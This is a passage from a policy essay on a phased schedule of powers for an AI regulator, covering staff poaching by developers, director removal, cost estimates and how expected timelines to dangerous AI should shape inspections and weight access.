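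Moving a power works only if another body can use it, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could in Idaho. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could perhaps take over tests of hacking ability. It was already testing Mythos 5 in September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). There is no reason to think it could judge a model's advice on growing a virus, so the biological tests would have to go to another body.

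After a breach, the agency needs security specialists; borrowed model testers are little help. It also needs an outside check before it resumes the activity that failed.

The removal of a director is harder to deal with. Staff and equipment may be unchanged, so the agency could pass every technical test the following week while its new head suppresses the results. Outside experts would not help if they reported to the same person. The schedule could require a new review of the agency's independence within 60 days and, in the meantime, send all serious findings directly to the panel. This might be the most a US law can achieve, because Congress probably can't protect the director's job.

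### Whether companies would poach inspectors

If an agency's power were suspended whenever it lost the required staff, developers would have a reason to hire those staff away. Suppose the law requires three people who can examine model weights and the agency has four. A developer could suspend inspections of the whole industry by hiring two of them at $1 million a year each. Nobody could prove the motive, because AI companies already want to hire these people.

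The schedule removes most of the incentive for companies to hire away inspectors, because inspections continue after a departure while the regulator gets outside help and is retested. The schedule could also charge the industry for that help, so a company that hired an inspector would pay part of the bill for a replacement.

Barring staff from joining a developer for a year after they leave would also discourage poaching, but it would make the agency's jobs less attractive to applicants. The government could pay former staff during that year. If the agency had forty specialists earning $250,000 each and a fifth left every year, this would cost $2 million a year, or a fifth of the American testing centre's budget.

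A cheaper option is to require the agency's own staff to disclose when they take a job with a developer. The July regulation has a similar rule for outside lawyers and experts whom a company hires to read the European Commission's unredacted files. They must tell the Commission if they later take a job with that company or a competitor, until three years after the investigation ends. Disclosure by agency staff would at least show whether one developer was hiring most of the inspectors.

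### Two years or twenty

Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within two years will find the schedule slow. The default date for weight examination is 12 months away, and one failed test delays it to 18. Eighteen months is three-quarters of those two years, but only 7.5% of the time available to someone who expects such systems in twenty years.

| Part of the schedule | If danger is two years away | If it is twenty years away |
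|---|---|---|
| Stages 1 and 3 | Begin within three months, using appointed outsiders | Begin on the dates above, mainly with permanent staff |
| Stage 2 | Start with the few largest clusters | Build a full register and train investigators |
| Stage 4 | Use an existing secure laboratory or do without | Reconsider once the agency has a long security record |
| Tests | Use short ones to find weaknesses, and rarely to delay a power | Use full ones, and redesign them every few years |
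| Spending | Borrow experts at almost any price | Fund university courses, careers and a secure budget |

On the earlier figures, even a weak agency does more good than harm when it works on a developer's premises, but not when it holds copies of the weights. Both sides of the disagreement over timing therefore have reason to start stage 3 early and hold back stage 4. Their disagreement mostly affects compute monitoring, which takes years to build properly, and the choice between borrowing experts and training them.

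Independence also matters more over twenty years, because an agency that has to last through several governments will probably face at least one that is hostile to it. Over two years, the shortage of competent people is likely to matter more than independence.

A legislature that doesn't know which view is right could use the twenty-year dates and add a clause that brings them forward. If the panel found that a model could, for example, carry out most of the work of developing its successor, every remaining default date for stages 1 to 3 would move to 30 days after the finding. Developers would lobby against such a finding. The panel could make it only with access to the companies' most advanced internal models, so the law would have to grant that access from the start.
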